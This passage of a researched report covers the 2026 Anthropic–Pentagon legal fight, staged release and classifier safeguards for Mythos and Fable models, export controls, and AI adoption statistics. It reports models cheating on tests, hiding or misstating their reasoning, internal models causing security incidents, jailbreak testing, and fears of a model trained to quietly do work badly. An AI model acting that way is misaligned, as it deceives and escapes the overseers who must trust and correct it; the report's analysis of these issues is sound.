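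Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. It objected to autonomous weapons because it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. It also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would permit too much. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic saw the designation as punishment for disagreeing in public, unrelated to security.

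Anthropic and the government disagree about whether refusing a contract term can make an American company a security risk. Both accept that the Pentagon may buy from someone else. The facts support Anthropic on models already in use. It can't reach, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and the government eventually conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other black-box model.

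The Pentagon's concern is more reasonable for future models, because Anthropic trains every replacement and could train one to refuse certain tasks. The military tests each new model before using it, but an open refusal is easier to detect than a slight tendency to do some work badly. The same concern applies to any lab with opinions about how its models should behave, though, and the government's own conduct suggests that few officials took it very seriously. In April, as the court noted, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

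### Two laws and two courts

Because the Pentagon had used two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on the same day in March, and they reached opposite results.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010 provision on sensitive military technology | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | District court, Northern District of California | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
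| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Present state | Judge has blocked the designation | Designation stands; Anthropic wants a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin in California first suspended the measures in March. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called her decision "a disgrace". In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system, and that the law didn't allow Hegseth to forbid defence contractors from doing unrelated business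 with the company. MeriTalk reported that her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it declined to suspend the other designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Its September ruling relied on the future-model argument. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it wouldn't perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny,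 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk in the Pentagon's own systems and in those its contractors run for it.

The reasoning worries other suppliers because it doesn't require proof of bad intent. On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Notice & Comment*, a blog on administrative law, had already pointed out that the Pentagon chose a rarely used statute when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three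 major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the court hadn't decided whether to rehear the case.

For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it, but those contractors can use Claude for everything else. The government called Claude a threat in March, but civilian agencies are now buying it again at a 40% discount.

### Deals with other governments

Governments and labs often announce their deals in similar language, even when the commitments are very different. The United Kingdom signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Both set out shared aims, such as finding uses for AI in public services, but neither is legally binding or obliges the government to buy anything. They shouldn't count as sales, though they may help a lab get meetings with departments that later become customers.

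OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, offering to help governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local needs. The programme's first project was a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI announced with several technology companies. Such projects can involve binding contracts worth billions of dollars, but these are mostly for construction, chips and power. They are little evidence of whether the country's civil servants use the models.

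California's deal is closer to an ordinary purchase. *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the state secured the deal in June 2026, while the federal government was still calling Anthropic a security risk. The discount is larger than the one GSA got four months later. Price agreements like these mainly bind the seller, by fixing what the lab may charge. The lab earns money only when an agency orders, so neither the discount nor the number of eligible employees measures sales.

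### Customer and regulator

California also has a law on frontier AI, so the state regulates a company whose products its agencies buy at half price. Federal officials are in the same position. The Securities and Exchange Commission told its staff to remove Claude in March, and Anthropic filed with the agency in October to sell shares. The administration also restricted two of Anthropic's strongest models for several weeks, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

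A government can act much faster as a customer than as a legislator. Seven weeks passed between Hegseth's order on contract language and the deadline he gave Anthropic, and Congress didn't vote on either. GSA puts its own AI terms, which protect government data, into its OpenAI agreement, so they apply to every agency that orders through it. A government that wanted labs to report security incidents or allow outside testing could also ask for that in its contracts.

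Contract terms are weaker than law in other respects. They apply only to labs that want the business, and often only to the model version sold to the government. Claude Gov already has different safeguards from the commercial model, so a condition on one needn't change the other. A purchasing official can also use a contract to remove safeguards, as the Pentagon tried to do, without the public debate that changing the law would bring.

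The government's bargaining power depends on how easily it can stop using a vendor's model. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, yet the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, while the Office of Personnel Management had blocked it in an afternoon. Roughly speaking, the personnel office only had to cut off a chat account, whereas the Pentagon had to remove a model that contractors had built into military software. As civilian agencies install agents in their own systems, they will also need longer to remove a model, and a regulator will find it harder to order a dangerous one off the market if doing so would stop tax refunds or veterans' claims.

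Governments can also put pressure on the labs that sell to them. A lab may hesitate to criticise the government's AI policy, or to say that a model isn't safe for some use, if the government could blacklist it in response. Lin's ruling would protect a lab that speaks up, while leaving the government free to buy from another company. Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing what the Pentagon asks (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

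## Who gets the strongest models, and when

A government or company can buy only the models a lab has put on sale, and those are rarely its strongest. A lab usually gives a new model first to its own staff, then to outside testers and a few selected organisations, and later to customers in general. Staged release means giving a model to selected users first, or selling it with some abilities blocked. Some months after general release, another developer may publish a model of similar ability that anyone can download. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which went through nearly every stage in 2026.

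### From Anthropic's staff to the public

While Anthropic was training Mythos Preview, early signs suggested that it would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, in case the model damaged the company's own systems. Mythos Preview passed, and staff got an early version on 24 February.

Testers found that the model could, without human help, discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested it for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic then decided not to put it on general sale. Anthropic's safety policy didn't require this, so another lab with a similar policy could have chosen to sell.

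Instead, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but promised up to $100 million of free use. That would average about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organisations, close to what one of its large customers spends in a year.

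On 2 June, Anthropic announced an expansion to around 200 organisations, which reportedly included Samsung and NATO (9to5Mac, 2026). A week later it put Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, on general sale.

| Stage | Date in 2026 | Days since staff got Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use inside Anthropic | 24 February | 0 |
| First selected partners | 7 April | 42 |
| Expansion to about 200 partners | 2 June | 98 |
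| Fable 5 on general sale | 9 June | 105 |
| Open model with a higher general score than Fable 5 | 4 November, at the latest | 253 |
| Vetted professionals can apply for Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 258 |

The table tracks a level of ability across several models, because Fable 5 was a successor to Mythos Preview. The public got a restricted version before most security professionals could apply for an unrestricted one.

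One day is very little time to review a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while Anthropic was monitoring its staff's use of the model. Nearly all the severe incidents involved early internal versions that customers never used. But internal use also exposes a lab to some of a new model's risk weeks before any customer can use it.

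### One model with two sets of permissions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together, and both were the same trained model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they also screened for work on building other frontier models. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered it and the user was told.

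Anthropic found that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. It would have happened much more often to a biology laboratory, because Opus handled most requests about biology. Anthropic acknowledged that it had made the classifiers too broad so that it could release the model sooner.

The safeguards were strong but not perfect. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the safeguards on almost any request. They found none in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it probably couldn't rule out such methods, so it aimed to make them slow and difficult enough that it could catch people using them.

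Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November models. Mythos costs the same as Fable, but customers have to qualify for it. Security teams and biomedical researchers apply through separate verification programmes. Security teams can also apply for advanced cyber abilities on the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. What Claude can be used for therefore depends partly on who the customer is. Our insurer could use Fable for claims while its security team applied for Mythos to test the claims system.

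Vetting works only if the lab knows its customers and can see misuse, which is one reason for the 30-day data requirement. Anthropic is developing a system that would look for misuse in data that customers store themselves. Until it is ready, eligible security customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from keeping any of their data can use Mythos 5.2 on those terms. Anthropic therefore can't go back and examine past requests from some users of the least restricted model.

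### Eighteen days under export controls

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence to export something. It covered any export or transfer of Mythos and Fable, including to foreign nationals employed by Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented.

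*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the order to a jailbreak that an Amazon researcher found in Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Anthropic replied that the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months. If so, the order left the weakness in place in other models, though a jailbreak does more harm in a model that is better at hacking.

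The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Under export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic often can't see who is using a customer's software, let alone that person's nationality. Reddie suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality.

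On 26 June, the Commerce Department let a list of companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and Anthropic said it would restore access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. In effect, the government put the models through a second staged release, with selected partners first and everyone else a few days later.

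Customers probably lost little, because few could have built anything important on Fable 5 in three days and the order didn't cover Opus 4.8. The partners who were using Mythos 5 to fix critical software lost more, at least for the first two weeks. The same order would do far more damage if it covered a model that companies had used for a year. If our insurer's claims agent depended on such a model, 18 days without it at 500 claims a day would leave 9,000 claims for people or another model to process.

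The legal basis is still uncertain. Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software or information that crosses a border, but Fable's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stayed in the United States, and users abroad accessed the model remotely. Commerce also didn't consult other departments through a formal review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

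### Reasons to sell and reasons to wait

Holding back a model costs a lab revenue. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, a nine-week delay in general sale, like the one for Mythos Preview, would cost nearly $1.2 billion. The lab might also permanently lose customers to a rival that releases a similar model in the meantime.

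A lab that is short of computing power loses less by limiting sales of a model. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge for usage until it had more capacity. Selling the model more widely would have left less computing power for other customers or for research.

Restricting a model can bring publicity too. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* describes calling a model "too dangerous" to release as a tactic OpenAI had already used with GPT-2, an early language model. Anthropic surely gained attention from Mythos Preview, but publicity doesn't explain why it later sold Fable with classifiers that sent paying customers to a weaker model.

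A lab's strongest commercial reason to delay selling a model may be that it can use the model itself. Claude writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models.

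Even the lower figures would mean valuable help for a lab competing to build the next model. A customer who buys Fable gets some of the same help, but Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop a rival lab from using it to build a frontier model. Because of this advantage, some proposals would also make a lab wait before using a much stronger model in its own research.

Internal use also makes a lab's progress hard for outsiders to judge. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. That is a plausible safety reason, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell how much each consideration mattered.

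*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a total above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was accurate, but readers might have assumed the speedup was well below two.

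The difference matters because Anthropic uses the pace of its research as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Models that staff doubt they can release

By November, some people inside the labs were questioning whether the last stage of release would happen. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, described models that were far more powerful than those on sale and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

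The usual methods of checking a model are becoming less reliable. Labs train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but Mills' sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it.

Some employees thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. One proposal was to keep future frontier models internal and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. A drug company, for example, might buy a list of promising molecules without prompting the model.

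OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people can't show how common their view is. But Anthropic's point about internal use is well supported. The worst behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared inside the company, and Mills reported that unreleased models had caused some of the industry's most serious security incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Restricting sales would reduce misuse by customers, but a model its own developer can't control could still do harm.

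### How long a restriction can last

A lab's restriction keeps an ability scarce only until people can get it elsewhere. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it without the classifiers a lab puts around its own service, and no government order can recall the copies. Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions for this reason. In the summer of 2026, Washington debated banning them and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

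In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) matched each open model with the first proprietary model on public sale that scored at least as high on a general index of ability, then counted the days between the two releases.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

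The lag between open and closed models is smallest on the day an open model is released and grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

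Open models may be further behind than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to tests they have seen.

Raschka's count also starts when a proprietary model goes on public sale, and he notes labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, which had gone on sale 148 days earlier. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using models of roughly that class for more than eight months, and its first partners for about seven. Both groups had a longer lead over users of open models than Raschka counted.

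A general score doesn't show whether an open model can hack as well as Mythos. After the Mythos launch, the security company Palo Alto Networks predicted that attackers would have comparable abilities within six months, and later shortened the forecast. Palo Alto sells protection against such attacks, but there is some support for its forecast. In late October, nearly seven months after the launch, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that an open model had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. That is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where to look.

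A lab can probably lengthen the gap somewhat by holding a model back, since rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't query. But rivals also make progress independently, so restricting sales seems likely to delay them by only months, perhaps a little longer for specialised skills. For hacking, that delay can be valuable if defenders use it to repair software and users install the repairs. It is less useful against a danger nobody can fix in that time.

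### Models that sales figures miss

From 24 February to 7 April, Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview but no customer could buy it, so it added nothing to the number of paying firms, their token use or Anthropic's revenue from them. It added to Anthropic's computing costs, but the published total doesn't separate the cost of training new models from the cost of running finished ones.

Sales are just as poor a guide to what the strongest models can do. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. The best Claude model that most companies could buy that month was Fable 5.2. A model that isn't for sale has a customer adoption rate of zero, however capable or dangerous it is. A government has to ask the lab about it or rely on outside testers such as METR, which didn't have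 unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

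## How many firms and people use it

In autumn 2026, about a quarter of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI, while more than half of the businesses that pay their bills through Ramp were buying it. Earlier that year, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put the share of firms using AI at 69%, based on a survey of executives in four countries. These figures can all be right, because the studies cover different firms, survey different people and define AI use differently.

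### The Census Bureau's fortnightly survey

The main official source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Each year the bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses and splits it into six panels (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). It surveys a different panel of about 200,000 every two weeks, so each business gets the questions once every 12 weeks.

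Firms don't have to answer, so the bureau gives more weight to replies from the states, sectors and size groups where fewer firms respond. It can't adjust for differences between firms that respond and firms that don't within the same group. If small builders who like computers are more willing than other small builders to fill in an online form, the survey will overstate how many builders use AI. The survey also leaves out farms, government bodies, religious organisations and self-employed people without employees.

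The bureau first asked about AI in September 2023, when 3.7% of firms said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the figure was about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025, the bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to about 18%.

That jump comes from the change in the question's wording, not from growth. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the old wording was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. If our insurer's staff used a chatbot only to write letters, the insurer could truthfully have answered no in September and yes in November. A government shutdown also stopped the survey for six weeks just before the change, so the bureau could not compare the two questions in the same fortnight.

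| Two weeks ending | Question | Firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| 19 April 2026 | Same | 19.8% |
| 4 October 2026 | Same | 24.6% |
| 18 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |
| 1 November 2026 | Same | 25.0% |

These rates come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by Kent Applied, a consultancy that tabulates the bureau's releases. Its April figure matches the 19.8% that the bureau published.

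#### "Super Intelligence"

The last two rows use a different name for AI because of an executive order that President Trump issued in September 2026. From 19 October, the bureau asked firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". It also changed its examples from technical ones, such as machine learning and natural language processing, to ones that include generative SI for marketing and SI-powered pricing. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) quotes both wordings.

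A strange name could lead some firms to answer no, while plainer examples could remind others that using a chatbot to write adverts counts. The two effects could cancel out, so the small change in the total doesn't prove that the wording made no difference. More firms also said they did not know whether they used it (13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026)), though nobody has established that the new name caused this. The bureau keeps those firms in the total when it calculates percentages, so confusion about the question lowers the measured adoption rate.

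#### Large and small firms

Willison averaged the last six surveys before the renaming, which together include every panel once.

| Employees | Firms using AI, average of six surveys to 4 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Part of the difference between large and small firms arises because large firms have more departments that could use AI. If every department had a one-in-ten chance of using AI, independently of the others, a firm with one department would have a 10% chance of counting as a user, and a firm with 20 would have an 88% chance, because one department is enough. The higher rate among large firms therefore doesn't show that their employees are keener on AI.

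Adoption also varies widely by industry. In the survey that closed on 3 May, the rate was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and 33.9% in finance and insurance, but only about 14% in retail.

Short-term trends in this survey can be misleading. In September 2025, Gizmodo and others reported that AI use at large companies was declining, after the rate for firms with more than 250 employees fell from about 14% to 12% over a few weeks. On the survey's broader question, the rate for those firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

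### One town with five adoption rates

Suppose a town has 100 firms. Ninety have 10 employees each and ten have 300 each, so there are 3,900 workers. In the last two weeks, 18 of the small firms and six of the large ones used AI. Another 14 small firms and two large ones used it earlier in the year but not in those two weeks. In 20 more small firms, employees use chatbots on personal accounts and haven't told the owner.

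| What the survey counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms whose owners or managers report use in the last two weeks | 24 of 100 | 24% |
| Firms whose owners or managers report use in the last year | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Firms where anyone, including staff, reports use in the last two weeks | 44 of 100 | 44% |
| Workers at firms that report use in the last two weeks | 1,980 of 3,900 | 51% |
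| Workers at firms that report use in the last year | 2,720 of 3,900 | 70% |

The rows differ only in the method of counting, yet their range is about as wide as the gap between the Census Bureau's rate and the executives' 69%. Weighting by employees has a similar effect in real data. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when each firm counts in proportion to its workforce. The weighted figure includes everyone who works at a firm that uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves, so a hospital with 300 staff adds all 300 to the total even if only its billing office has a chatbot.

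The highest published rates come from surveys in which large organisations are common. *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025. McKinsey's 2026 survey found that nearly nine in ten organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that 36% of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Few firms in the Census sample are close to that size.

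A regulator estimating how many businesses would have to comply with a rule needs the share of firms that use AI. If it wants to know how many people work for an employer that uses AI, a share that weights each firm by its number of employees is better.

### What firms pay for

Payment records don't depend on a survey respondent knowing what colleagues use. Ramp counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product or service. In October 2026, the overall adoption rate was 56.8%, with 44.8% of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic and 40.6% paying OpenAI, according to Kharazian. Those two shares add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of customers, or about half of those paying for AI, must have paid both companies. This suggests that many firms add a second lab without dropping the first.

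Ramp's rate is much higher than the government's mainly because its customers, as Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) acknowledges, tend to be more "tech-forward" than typical American businesses. The report also argues that actual use is probably higher than its index shows, because the index misses free tools and personal accounts. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that the index misses AI features built into other software. The index can also overstate use, because it counts a firm that pays for 30 seats and never uses them.

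It would be convenient if Ramp's rate were always some fixed multiple of the national one, but the sectors don't bear that out.

| | Ramp, March 2026 | Census, March to May 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 50.4% | 18.9% | 2.7 |
| Finance | 68% | 33.9% | 2.0 |
| Retail | 44% | about 14% | 3.1 |
| Health care | 36% | 21.0% | 1.7 |

AI adoption in health care is above average in the Census survey but well below average among firms that manage their spending through Ramp. The sector definitions differ slightly (the Census figure includes social assistance, such as child care), but the firms that use Ramp may also be unusual in different ways in each sector. A retailer that uses Ramp, for example, is probably less typical of its sector than a clinic that does.

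Ramp's statements about adoption are not always consistent. Its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* said in June that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%" and that Ramp would focus instead on how intensively they use it. At the time, Ramp's index of businesses paying for AI was just over 50%. Both could be true only if nearly all the firms that weren't paying used free tools, and neither Ramp nor the Census Bureau has shown that. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* later described new adoption as still growing but slowing. Adoption rose 0.66 percentage points in September and one point in October.

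Other payment studies use a looser definition. JPMorganChase, which studies small businesses, counts a firm as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service, and as a user only if it pays during the period being measured. Suppose 20 firms start paying in January, then in June ten of them cancel and five others sign up. By July there are 25 adopters but only 15 users. The share of people or firms that have "ever" used AI can't fall, so it doesn't show when customers start to leave.

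### Asking workers and households

Workers report more AI use than their employers do. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a survey of individuals, about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025 (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). At about that time, only 18% of firms in the Census survey said they used AI, and those firms employed 32% of the workers the survey covered.

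So even if every employee of those firms had used AI, they would account for less than 41% of workers. The other AI users must work elsewhere. Some are civil servants or self-employed people, whom the Census survey leaves out. Others probably work for firms that answered no because the person filling in the form didn't know, which fits the evidence that many employees use personal chatbot accounts at work. The firm survey therefore comes closer to measuring the AI use that a business recognises as its own. That may be the right measure for a rule about company systems, but it is the wrong one for estimating how much confidential data employees paste into chatbots.

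Work use has grown quickly. In 2024 the same survey found that 26.4% of employed people had used generative AI at work, while 33.7% of all respondents had used it outside work. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites these figures but warns that people may underreport their use because they think it looks bad. To avoid that problem, the paper uses software records of browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024.

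They found that richer and younger households took up ChatGPT much faster, and that the gap was widening. But the data didn't include phones. If poorer households do more browsing on phones, as seems likely, the income gap in actual use is smaller than the gap measured on home computers. The records also end in 2024, so they can't show whether the gap has closed since.

### Other countries

*Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) reports that Canada's statistics agency found planned use of AI among businesses had more than doubled since 2024, but 52.7% had no plans to use it. That leaves at most 47.3% with plans, and fewer if some businesses were unsure. Plans are weaker evidence of adoption than payments or use over a two-week period, so the Canadian figure shouldn't be ranked alongside the American ones.

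The British government's survey, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), avoids some of these difficulties because it covers not only the share of firms using AI but also the percentage of their staff who use it, how often they do so and how much the firm spends. With those answers from the same businesses, a statistician can distinguish a firm with one enthusiastic user from one that has changed how it works.

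Countries differ much more in use per person. For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) analysed a million conversations on Claude's consumer service. They divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means that the two shares are equal.

| Country | Score, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Israel | 7 |
| Singapore | 4.57 |
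| Australia | 4.10 |
| South Korea | 3.73 |
| Canada | 2.9 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

The average working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as the average one in Nigeria. The index doesn't show how much of that gap comes from more people using Claude and how much from each user having more conversations. It also covers only Claude, and countries differ in which chatbot they prefer. But use rises with national income, as it did for earlier technologies, and the gap is too wide for a preference for ChatGPT to explain much of it.

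Use also varies widely within the United States, where Washington, D.C. scored 3.82 and Utah 3.78, both ahead of California. Coding made up over half of Claude use in India but about a third worldwide, so early users in countries with low scores may be mostly programmers.

AI adoption can differ widely between people and firms in the same country. Canada's residents were among the heaviest users of Claude per head in 2025, but a year later more than half of its businesses had no plans to use AI.

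### When half of American firms might use AI

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Adoption is slow while few firms have seen the technology work, fastest when about half have adopted it, and slow again when only reluctant firms are left. The simplest curve of this kind is the logistic curve, which becomes a straight line if each adoption rate *p* is replaced by its logit:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

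The fraction inside the brackets is the number of users for each non-user. At 24.6% it is 0.326, or about one user for every three non-users. Growth along a logistic curve multiplies this ratio by the same amount every year. The two readings from the period when the Census question stayed the same give the speed:

- On 16 November 2025, logit(0.173) = −1.565.
- On 4 October 2026, logit(0.246) = −1.120.
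- The increase is 0.444 over 322 days, or about 0.50 a year.

At that speed, the ratio of users to non-users rises by about 65% a year. The logit has to rise by 1.120 to reach 0, the point at which half of American firms use AI. At 0.504 a year, that would take 2.2 years, until December 2028. The share would reach 80%, a logit of 1.386, in September 2031.

Older data support the assumed speed. Under the narrower question, use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later, a rate of about 0.53 a year. The reworded survey's result of 25.0% is also close to the line, which gives 25.3% for 1 November 2026.

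Firms' forecasts of their own AI use were too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the share of users to grow by more than a quarter in six months and it grew by 14%. The forecasts had improved by the end of 2025. More than 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were, according to TechInformed's account of research by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The Federal Reserve (2026) likewise found that 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, which was close to the actual rate in June. The logistic line implies just under 30% in April 2027, and firms' stated plans should show well before then whether that is realistic.

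#### What could move the date

The projection assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. Some may never have a reason to, or may never recognise the AI in their accounting software as AI. If the ceiling were 60% of firms, the formula would become ln(*p* / (0.6 − *p*)), the same two readings would put the halfway mark a year later, and the rate would never reach 80%. The data so far can't show which ceiling is right, because logistic curves with high and low ceilings look almost the same until adoption nears the lower ceiling.

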